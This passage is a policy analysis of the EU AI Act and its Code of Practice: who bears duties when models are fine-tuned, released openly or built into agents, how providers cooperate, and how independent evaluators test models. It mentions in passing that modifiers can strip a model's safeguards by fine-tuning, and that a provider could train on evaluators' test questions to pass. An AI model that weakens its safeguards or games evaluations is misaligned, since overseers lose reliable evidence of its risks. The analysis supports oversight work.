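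One proposal would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a short, structured review of consequences. The review is based on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how easily someone would detect them. If the review revealed major new risks, the company would become a provider however little compute it had used, but the duties in Article 55 would apply only if those risks were systemic. For example, connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files might change the company's status, while connecting it to an ordinary company archive usually would not.

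This would catch more of the dangerous cases, but the company making the change would conduct the review and would face much heavier duties if the result were bad. Hacker and Holweg themselves say that firms should arrange their roles and contracts to avoid becoming providers. A company that removes safeguards on purpose is also unlikely to report honestly on the consequences.

Regulators could instead measure how the model's behaviour has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose giving the original and modified models the same tests and comparing either their overall capabilities or their individual answers. Compute and the amount of new data are easier to measure and could replace these tests once experiments had shown how well they predict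 the change. The researchers leave the threshold to policymakers because they see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. Direct testing would detect a small but harmful change, though it would also oblige every modifier to test its model extensively to find out whether it had any duties.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also doubt that original providers can foresee the effects of smaller changes. The researchers know of no way to work out in advance the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they are sceptical that anyone will develop one soon. Providers can still prepare for the most obvious danger, which is that some people will try to remove the safeguards, by trying it themselves to see how easily it works. But they cannot test every dataset that a customer might use.

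The Commission has some room to act against a modifier below the one-third threshold, because the main criterion is a significant change in the model and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. But its own guidance makes this harder. The guidelines state that a model may exceptionally qualify as general-purpose below the compute threshold, but their section on modifiers contains no such statement. The FAQ also says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with exceeding one third. A company that had relied on that answer would have a reasonable defence.

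### Openly released weights

The gap matters most for models that anyone can download. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists duties that legislators could place on original developers to reduce the risks from other people's modifications: monitoring modifications, restricting certain kinds, vetting customers before letting them modify the model, and sharing information about its capabilities and limitations. Once a developer has published the weights, only sharing information remains practical.

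A provider that releases a systemic-risk model openly still has all its duties under Article 55. Providers of less capable open models are exempt from some documentation duties, but they lose that exemption if they restrict use beyond proportionate safety terms. A provider of a systemic-risk model has no such exemption to lose, so its licence can forbid any modifications, though that ban would be hard to enforce against anonymous downloaders.

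The Code requires signatories to choose safety mitigations that take the model's release strategy into account. For an open release, this should mean relying little on filters and account bans that work only on the provider's servers, because a downloaded copy runs without them. The Code's security commitment, which is meant to prevent theft and unauthorised release, ends once the weights are public, which is reasonable because there is no longer anything to steal. The provider of an open model therefore has to do most of its safety work before release, when it can still change the model or keep the weights private. Afterwards it can watch for problems and warn people, but existing copies will remain in circulation even if the Commission orders a recall.

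Suppose someone downloads the model from the earlier example, weakens its safeguards using 10^22 operations and uploads the result to a repository. Under the one-third test, neither this person nor the repository is the provider of a new model. The original provider is the only remaining candidate for responsibility, but the guidelines do not settle whether the altered copy is still its model. They treat later development by or on behalf of the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, and say only that "different considerations apply" when someone else makes the change.

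The better reading is that the original provider should have considered such alterations before release, since Article 55 also covers risks from release and use. If it did so properly and had good grounds for releasing the model, there may be no breach of Article 55 by anyone, even if the altered copy causes serious harm. (A modifier may still be liable for damages under civil law.)

The guidelines also don't specify whether the compute used in successive modifications is added together. Three companies could modify a model one after the other, each using 30% of the original training compute. Together they would have used 90% of it, yet each could claim to be below the threshold.

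There is a case for accepting some of this uncertainty. According to the Act's preamble, open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. A rule that made providers answer for everything others did with their models would come close to banning open release. This is a reason to limit the original provider's responsibility, but it doesn't explain why a person who deliberately weakens a model's safeguards should have no duties under Article 55.

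### Agents built on another company's model

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account, with little human supervision. A company can turn another company's model into an agent without retraining it, by adding tools and deciding what the agent may do with them. This uses no training compute, so it cannot meet the one-third test, and the Article 55 duties stay with the model's provider.

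Yet an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its surroundings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine. The first version lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, but the experiment shows that an agent that does well in one setting may do badly in another.

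The model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when another company combines the model with particular tools and permissions. The Code partly addresses this by having signatories test their models with tools and as part of larger systems. But Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that providers cannot complete risk management for agents before release, and that it has to continue wherever the agents are used.

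The agent's builder knows its tools and permissions best, but the builder's main duties depend on whether the agent counts as high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) observes that it can be especially hard to determine an agent's intended purpose, and therefore its risk class. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as described by Gardhouse and colleagues, would classify a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If the Commission keeps this approach, many more builders of general-purpose agents could have to follow the high-risk rules once those rules apply.

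An agent's power and danger may come largely from a tool made by a third company, which the Act treats as neither a model provider nor a system provider. The Act requires supplier contracts only for high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these contracts will produce the necessary exchange of information. Sun and colleagues also find that unclear definitions leave it uncertain who has a provider's duties when several companies supply a system's components.

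Gardhouse and colleagues call the result a "many-hands problem", in which several companies shape what an agent does but none has a complete view of the resulting risks or full responsibility for them. The builder or user of an agent may have a formal duty to manage its risks but lack the information or technical means to monitor it and override its actions. When agents from different companies interact, no company can gather all the relevant information. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool what companies already report under the Act.

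The article also considers the approach of California and New York, which attach the strictest duties to large developers instead of to particular models or systems. This approach avoids some disputes about classification but could fail to cover a highly capable agent from a small company.

The model's provider is still responsible for agents built on the model, and Gardhouse and colleagues agree that some dangers are best dealt with in the model itself, such as its tendency to reproduce sensitive training data. The criticism is strongest where the danger comes from the permissions a builder gives an agent. If a builder lets an agent make payments or change software without human approval, the builder may be the only one who knows this before something goes wrong, and it can remove the permission at once. Unless the agent is high-risk, the Act does not require the builder to assess what that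 permission might lead to.

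## What does the Code of Practice ask providers to do together with others?

A provider usually learns what permissions a customer has given an agent only if the customer tells it. The Act rarely requires customers to share this information, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* cannot, because only providers sign it. The Code's safety chapter therefore focuses on what providers should ask, share and disclose. It contains some firm commitments, but most of its provisions on cooperation are optional.

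### The Principle of Cooperation

In recital (e) of the chapter, headed "Principle of Cooperation", signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. They also recognise the importance of working with licensees, downstream modifiers and downstream providers on systemic risk, and of engaging experts and lay people from civil society, academia and elsewhere to understand a model's effects. Under the recital, cooperation may involve agreements to share information, provided that these protect sensitive information and comply with EU law. The recital also mentions cooperation with the AI Office, which Article 53(3) of the Act already requires.

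Signatories "recognise" the importance of some things without promising to do them. Their promises come later, in the numbered measures, where they state what they "will" do. Even there, many forms of cooperation appear only after the words "such as" or in a list of examples. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a signatory must do, but it has no such definition for "such as".

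| Stakeholder | What signatories "will" do | What the Code gives as an example or option | What signatories only recognise as valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office and scientific panel | Consider their information when identifying risks; give the AI Office the Framework and Model Reports | Joint studies with regulators | Collaboration between providers, researchers and regulators |
| Independent external evaluators | Have them test the model and give them free access after release, with exceptions | – | – |
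| Downstream modifiers and downstream providers | Tell them about available channels for reporting serious incidents | Offer them tools to reduce risk | Work with them on assessing and mitigating risk |
| Researchers and other experts | – | Interviews, expert panels, joint studies | Engage them to understand the model's effects |
| Affected people and civil society | – | Surveys, community consultations, frequent dialogue | Engage expert or lay representatives |
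| Competing providers | – | Joint forecasts | Share evaluation methods and infrastructure |
| Governments and others with a say in release decisions | Describe whether and how their input influences the decision | – | – |

The firmest provisions concern the AI Office and independent evaluators. Downstream companies, which know most about how people use a model, are mentioned mainly in the recital. This may be because a provider cannot promise that its customers will answer its questions, although it could have promised to ask them.

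A signatory that never consulted its customers might still fall short of the Code, as it might under Article 55, because many of the Code's measures call for "appropriate" action, which the glossary defines as action suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. But the Code lets providers work with incomplete knowledge. In the Model Report, they must explain their "uncertainties and assumptions" about how others will use the model and build it into systems, so a provider that doesn't know can make an assumption and disclose it.

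### Outside information in the risk assessment

Outsiders can first influence the assessment when a signatory lists possible systemic risks. Under Measure 2.1, the signatory must take into account relevant information that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts sends it or publishes. It must do the same with information from other bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The Code gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example.

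A signatory does not have to agree with this information. If the panel warned that models could destabilise financial markets, a signatory could examine the warning and conclude that its own model poses no such systemic risk. It could not rule out the four risks that the Code names in this way. The Code also does not oblige the AI Office or the panel to send any information. The panel is also new to its work. Its second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first that members attended in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026).

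Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information about each risk they identify that does not depend on any particular model. The suggested methods include web searches, literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels, surveys and community consultations. Signatories choose among them based on the breadth and depth the risk requires. A review of published research may be enough for some technical questions, but it would be a poor substitute for talking to teenagers or their teachers if the risk were young people's dependence on chatbots.

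Where consultation takes place, it can affect model evaluations, because signatories must use the information from Measure 3.1 in designing them. If teachers reported that pupils trusted a chatbot more after several weeks of personal conversation, a provider that tested for manipulation only in single exchanges would have to explain why that was adequate.

After release, Measure 3.5 requires post-market monitoring. Signatories must gather information about the model's capabilities, behaviour and effects, and must consider eleven example methods. Several of these involve other people:

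- collecting feedback from end users and offering anonymous reporting channels;
- paying people who find flaws, through "bug bounties";
- supporting community-run evaluations and public leaderboards;
- holding frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders;
- studying the model together with academics, civil society, regulators or independent researchers.

A provider can use the remaining methods, such as analysing logs or searching online forums for signs of misuse, so it is largely free to monitor without consulting anyone. However, Measure 3.5 requires a signatory that builds its model into its own system to monitor the model there too. OpenAI must do this for ChatGPT, but no equivalent rule covers a hospital program that another company has built on an OpenAI model. The general duty to monitor the model's effects still applies to such a program, but the provider decides how to find out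 about them.

Measure 5.1 lists examples of safety mitigations, including giving other actors tools to reduce the risk. A provider could offer agent developers a component that stops every payment until a person approves it, or give a medical software firm a filter for implausible drug doses. The measure also lists communication protocols and monitoring tools for agents from different companies. All of this helps downstream companies act, but the Code cannot make them use the tools. Signatories must also assess how far their mitigations work as planned, so a provider should not count a filter as protection if most of its customers have switched it off.

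### Who decides whether to release the model?

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory's Framework must describe whether, and by what process, outside actors, including governments, influence its decisions to develop, release or use a model. Measure 7.2 requires the same kind of explanation for the particular model in its Model Report, including whether and how independent evaluators affected the decision. Both measures require disclosure, not consultation, so a provider that consulted nobody beyond the required evaluators could comply by saying so.

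The provider decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory writes its own criteria for this. For the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory also adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable by these criteria. Otherwise it must, as necessary, withhold, restrict or recall the model, improve its safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

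No evaluator, customer or authority has a vote or veto at this point. The AI Office does not approve models before release. It receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If it considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. People may therefore use a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees all the evidence.

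This arrangement leaves a company to judge the safety of a product it hopes to profit from. Its advantage is that it is clear who made the decision. If the AI Office had to approve each model, a provider could later answer any accusation by pointing to the approval.

### Cooperation between competitors

Competing providers have good reasons to share evaluation methods. A sound test of whether a model helps people make pathogens takes specialists months to develop, and each company would otherwise have to develop its own. Results from the same test are also easier to compare. But if a shared test misses a danger in one model, it will probably miss it in all of them. If the questions leak into training data, the test becomes useless to every provider.

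The Code also allows providers to forecast together. Under Measure 1.1, each signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys "produced with other providers". A good forecast would give the AI Office and outside evaluators time to prepare before a model has a dangerous capability.

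Joint forecasts are hard to make while every company defines its own tiers. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (28 May 2026), the public version of its Framework, a model reaches the third biological tier if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of engineering a dangerous agent without human help once connected to the right equipment. Anthropic's comparable threshold, "CB-2", concerns help for experts and the pursuit of novel weapons, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse dangerous biological requests. The two definitions overlap, but a highly automated model could conceivably meet OpenAI's before Anthropic's. A forecast that combined the companies' dates would therefore mean little unless they first agreed on a common definition.

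Signatories must also consider relevant information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, although their competitors have no duty to supply it. A signatory can skip parts of its assessment if its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". Another company's model can serve as the reference only if the signatory has all the information about it needed for a full assessment, including its parameters, and few companies would give a competitor that much information.

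The signatories founded a Signatory Taskforce in January 2026 to help them apply the Code consistently. The AI Office chairs it, according to the European Commission. In March the Taskforce discussed forecasts and harmful manipulation, both of which are difficult for a single company to assess. Work on manipulation seems to be the less developed of the two. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four named risks, but OpenAI's public framework sets out tiers for only three. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI may be right, but this approach is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement.

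The meeting of 17 July dealt with post-market monitoring. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) that the AI Office explained how providers can analyse real-world use to supplement their pre-release tests. To do this for downloaded models, providers would need information from the companies that use them.

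The same meeting also covered the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' frameworks. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* (2026) describes these clauses as covering cases where a provider might change its safety approach because competitors are releasing capable but potentially unsafe models. The AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

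These clauses have some logic, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second model that offers the same help adds less risk than the first did. But under the Code, the question is whether the risks from the signatory's own model are acceptable, and a competitor's carelessness doesn't make that model any safer. One company could also relax its safeguards because of a competitor, and the competitor could then cite that decision to relax its own. Signatories can discuss this in the Taskforce under the AI Office's supervision, but that helps less if the competitor has not signed the Code, as was the case with Meta.

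Companies also exchange information outside the Code, notably through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it has used the Forum, and its work with the American and British government institutes that test AI models, to support shared safety research, external testing and clearer evaluation standards.

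The Forum's exchanges are voluntary, and a warning shared between its members need not reach the AI Office or providers outside the Forum. However, the Code's definition of a similar model refers to both public and private information available to the signatory, so a signatory that has received a confidential warning about such a model has to consider it in its own assessment.

### What competition law and trade secrets rule out

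Neither the Act nor the Code exempts safety work from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements or coordinating their conduct in ways that restrict competition. Exchanging information can be enough to break this rule if it reveals to competitors what a company intends to do on the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

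A case from the car industry may show where cooperation between competitors becomes illegal. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies' common standard for the tank's filler neck or their joint development of dosing software, which were legitimate technical cooperation.

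By analogy, AI companies should be fairly safe if they develop tests together or warn each other about a new way around safeguards. They would be in danger if they agreed not to exceed the minimum in the Code. Exchanging release dates, prices or plans for future models would also be risky.

Joint forecasts come closer to sharing commercially sensitive information, because the date on which a company expects to reach a new risk tier reveals something about its next product. Publishing only an average helps, but not much when there are few participants. Suppose three companies report an average of 18 months until their next tier. A company whose own estimate was 12 months can calculate that the other two average 21. The AI Office may be better placed to combine the estimates. It already receives each signatory's estimates in an unredacted Framework, so it could prepare a joint forecast without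 the companies sharing theirs with each other, as long as the result did not expose their individual plans.

The hardest case is an agreement among providers not to release models they fear are too dangerous until better safeguards exist. This would be the obvious remedy for a race between them, but Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that limit production or technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that bring sufficient benefits to consumers, are indispensable to those benefits and do not eliminate competition. The providers would have to prove that their agreement meets all these conditions. The AI Office's presence in the Taskforce would not protect them, because EU courts excuse companies only when the law leaves them no choice, and the Code is voluntary. Each provider may still decide independently to hold a model back, and Measure 4.2 requires it to do so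 if it finds the risk unacceptable.

Trade secrets are another obstacle to sharing information. EU law protects information that is commercially valuable because it is secret, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner may share it under a confidentiality agreement, but careless disclosure can end the protection. The Code addresses this for some recipients. The AI Office must treat what it receives as confidential under Article 78 of the Act, and evaluators who need commercial secrets must agree to protect them. The Code has no such terms for downstream providers or affected people, who would need separate agreements or have to accept less information. Customers also have secrets, so a hospital's software supplier, for example, may be unable to send its logs to the model's provider because they contain patients' data and details of the supplier's own product.

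### A biological risk from start to finish

Suppose a provider discovers before release that its new model can help people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. This is one of the Code's four named risks, so the provider has to analyse it in full. It reviews the literature, interviews biologists and tests the model.

The AI Office may be able to help with the tests. In February 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio announced that the AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that will monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code does not oblige the AI Office to give providers the resulting tests, but providers must take into account any relevant findings it sends them.

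The provider also hires an outside laboratory to measure how much difference the model makes. The laboratory asks volunteers to carry out harmless tasks, some with the model's help and some without. It must follow its contract and ordinary laboratory safety law. It has no duty under Article 55 and does not decide whether the measured difference is acceptable.

The provider responds by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters. It keeps the weights private, repeats the tests and concludes that the public version is acceptable. A vaccine institute then complains that the filters block its legitimate research. *BioTIER* lists excessive refusal among the problems with current safeguards, and finds little guidance on controlled access for verified researchers. Most policies assume that a model is either open to the public or closed.

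The provider decides to give the institute "trusted access", a version with fewer restrictions for vetted users. In return, the institute agrees by contract to check its staff's identities, keep records and report suspicious use. Article 55 and the Code do not apply to the institute. It would probably have no duties under Article 26 either, even after those rules take effect, because biological research is not among the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The provider must assess the less restricted version as well, because the Code's definition of a model covers versions with few or no safeguards. The Model Report must explain how the risks of each version differ.

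A year later, a member of the institute's staff uses the model with a protein-design tool to plan something dangerous, and orders the necessary DNA from a synthesis company. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) rates protein design as a moderate risk in isolation, but a higher one when the user is an insider or can have the design synthesised, and both conditions apply here. The synthesis company may be the last organisation able to stop the plan before the design is synthesised. It can check the customer and compare the order with known dangerous sequences, but an unfamiliar sequence may not match any of them, and a respected institute may arouse little suspicion. The AI Act and the Code place no duty on the synthesis company, so any requirement to screen orders comes from other laws, its contracts or its own policy.

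In this case the company rejects the order and alerts the institute, which informs the provider as agreed. The provider blocks the account and examines its logs. The Code calls such an event a "near miss", meaning it could have become a serious incident but did not. If the near miss materially undermines the provider's reasons for considering the model acceptable, the provider must reassess the risk and update the Model Report. It must give the AI Office the update within five business days of confirming it.

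The AI Office can then question the provider. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. The Office could also warn other signatories, though the Code does not require it to, and they would have to consider the warning in their own assessments.

If the institute had kept quiet about what happened to protect its reputation, the provider might never have found out. The institute would have broken its contract, but not the AI Act. The synthesis company could not easily have informed the provider instead, because a DNA order need not show that someone used AI to design the sequence, let alone which model they used.

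### The gaps that GovAI found

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI on 19 October 2026, identifies three obstacles to supervising this kind of risk. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office cannot easily compare their evaluations. They have mostly tested models in the form offered to the general public and have paid less consistent attention to other settings, such as trusted access. And outsiders can see little of how providers monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings.

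The report makes nine recommendations. Its priorities include evaluating the biological risks of trusted access, setting up monitoring and incident procedures, and reporting how well safeguards withstand attempts at misuse. It also recommends that providers state in advance what they will do when a model reaches a given capability threshold, and report in a standard format how much a model helps with biological tasks.

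The Code already covers model versions with fewer safeguards, so the gap in trusted access seems to lie more in practice than in the text. But the Code does not specify how to test a version that only vetted biologists can use. The relevant danger there may be an insider with real expertise, and tests on volunteers with basic training would reveal little about that. Sudarshan, Kara and colleagues say that some of their recommendations need further action by the AI Office, such as new guidance or a revised Code.

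A standard reporting format would be useful even without such changes, because the AI Office could see whether two providers had measured the same thing. But the priorities all concern what providers evaluate, do and report. They could lead a provider to write better contracts with institutes like the one in the example, but they would not give those institutes or DNA-synthesis companies any duties under the Act. GovAI also belongs to the consortium working on these risks for the AI Office, so it is not an entirely detached observer.

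### What OpenAI says it does

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI published an account of responsible AI in Europe that describes how it cooperates with others. It brings outside experts into model testing through its Red Teaming Network, and it works with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum. Its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity lets defenders use capabilities that could also help attackers. Since May, it has worked with EU and national cyber agencies, companies and operators of critical infrastructure to give them its most advanced cyber models.

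OpenAI's public framework is worded more cautiously. It says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and other stakeholders, and that it uses feedback from academics, industry bodies and governments "where appropriate". For expert consultations, this is close to the Code, which also leaves the choice of method to the provider. The public framework is only a summary, and the full version sent to the AI Office may contain firmer procedures.

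OpenAI says less about learning from the companies that build on its models. The Code lists examples of reasons to update a Model Report, including a material change in how the model is used or integrated into AI systems, whoever makes those systems. The matching example in OpenAI's framework mentions the model's use or its integration into "OpenAI's systems". Both lists contain only examples, and "use" may still cover customers' products, but the narrower wording leaves out the integrations that OpenAI is least likely to know about.

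OpenAI gives its customers model documentation, safety information and usage policies. On a help page for them, *EU AI Act*, it correctly states that customers are responsible for assessing and meeting their own legal obligations. But neither the July account nor the framework describes a regular procedure for asking downstream providers what they have built or what has gone wrong. The framework mentions feedback and reporting forms, which depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to report it.

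The framework's wording on independent evaluators departs further from the Code. OpenAI lists them among the outside experts whose input it "may" seek, but under the Code, signatories "will" have them test each model unless one of two exceptions applies.

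## What part do independent evaluators play, and does it relieve the provider?

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a signatory to have qualified independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risk before release, in addition to running its own tests. This leaves the signatory less choice than OpenAI's "may" suggests. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but lets a provider use its own staff, so a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that it needs no outside testers.

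Outside testing is part of the full risk assessment, which a signatory must repeat if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the model acceptable. It must normally repeat the assessment every six months for its most capable models, although it can reuse any parts that are still valid.

### The two exceptions

A signatory can skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that already counts as safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator but could not appoint one.

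The similarity test in Appendix 2 begins with choosing a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference if its provider has completed the full assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve. In either case, there must be no other good reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable. The signatory also needs enough visibility into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that signatories have this visibility into their own models.

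The signatory then compares the new model with the reference and must be able to show that:

- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
- no known difference in design, capabilities or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

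It makes this comparison separately for each risk. Suppose a provider releases a small, cheap version of its flagship model after training it further on virology. The small model may be similarly safe for cyber offence but still need outside testing for biological risk.

The exception makes sense for such cheaper versions, and a new flagship can rarely use it because companies build flagships to score higher than their predecessors. The rule on older models is also of little use to frontier developers, even though nobody may ever have assessed those models by the Code's standards, because a model released today that scored no higher than OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus would be far behind the frontier. A more practical weakness is that if the reference model loses its safe status, the signatory has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

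The other exception applies when a signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must start its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint one, it may go ahead without outside tests but must count their absence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much weight to give this uncertainty.

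### The terms of the work

Under the Code's glossary, an evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

A qualified evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. If it needs access to commercial secrets, it must agree to protect them. Appendix 3.4 suggests that expertise, for any testing team inside or outside the company, means having a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a recognised evaluation method, or having worked in the field for three years.

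Appendix 3.4 also requires the signatory to give these teams, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and data on its internal computations. The signatory must also provide information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results, along with enough computing power and engineering support to find errors that make the model look weaker than it is.

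Access to a version with few safeguards matters to evaluators because refusals hide what a model can do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 could check how well the blocks work, but would learn much less about what an attacker could do after getting around them.

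The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for testing with most risks and methods. This is an example, so a signatory could defend a shorter period for a simple test, and a study with human volunteers may need much longer. If a provider holds a public call of 20 business days and then allows the same time for testing, it needs at least eight weeks before release, not counting time for contracts or any repairs to the model.

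Commercial pressure works against such a timetable. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has warned that fierce competition may lead companies to release products without enough testing, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). She also said that some models are now so powerful that they are increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing takes highly qualified specialists, experience and enough time.

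Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of test runs by independent evaluators without their express permission. Otherwise a signatory could learn the questions and train its next model to pass.

### How much access do evaluators get?

Outsiders can't easily check whether evaluators receive the access and resources the Code requires. The signatory must describe these in its Model Report or have the evaluators send the information directly to the AI Office. But any public summary of the report need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level, so a provider can comply without telling the public how many days its evaluators had or which version of the model they tested.

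Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the *Financial Times*, the company did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test the model before release, although it gave access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing of one of its models.

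The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The article adds that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier and an earlier Mythos model in April, so skipping the Mythos 5.1 tests may have been a single decision rather than a policy.

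Leaving out the British institute would not in itself breach the Code, because signatories choose their own evaluators. They must explain that choice in the Model Report, based on the evaluators' qualifications. A signatory that used another qualified and independent tester has met the requirement in Appendix 3.5, even if the British institute knew the signatory's models better.

Some outside involvement falls short of evaluation. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would show the redacted passages to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a useful check on what the company withholds from the public, but reviewing a report does not involve testing the model.

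### Testing after release

Under Measure 3.5, evaluators get separate access once a model is on the market. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of them free access to the most capable released version for the risk concerned, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both, if available. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories can give access over the internet, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the model's weights. They must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators, which may be stricter for the version with the fewest safeguards.

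A signatory may use the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train its models on the test data without permission. It also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. A lawsuit or a blocked account would be an obvious breach of that promise. The protection applies as long as the evaluators:

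- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory has expressly allowed it;
- do not intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they do come across such data, collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as they can;
- do not deliberately use their access to do anything that would seriously endanger the public;
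- do not use their findings to threaten the signatory, its users or others in the value chain;
- follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The last condition could have let companies suppress unfavourable findings, so the Code limits how long the procedure can delay publication. The limit is normally 30 business days, or about six weeks, after the signatory learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. This would justify withholding a newly discovered way to extract instructions for a weapon, but not findings that are merely embarrassing.

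The protection probably doesn't cover everyone who finds a flaw. It appears in a measure about evaluators given access by the signatory, so a researcher who tests a model through an ordinary customer account may have to rely on the company's terms of use. A promise against "legal or technical" retaliation also doesn't clearly stop a company from choosing a different evaluator next time.

Evaluators don't need the provider's permission to test a model whose weights are public. They can remove the safeguards themselves and take as long as they like, but downloading the model doesn't give them its training data or the developer's earlier test results. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European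 systems.

### The evaluator reports and the provider decides

The signatory decides whether to release a model, and an outside evaluator's report does not certify the model for release. The signatory must justify its decision in detail in the Model Report and explain whether and how the evaluators' input informed it. It must also attach any available evaluator reports, though attaching them does not imply endorsement. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

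Confidentiality agreements can limit which of these reports the signatory attaches. But the Model Report must also contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, so a signatory could not use such an agreement to omit an unfavorable result altogether.

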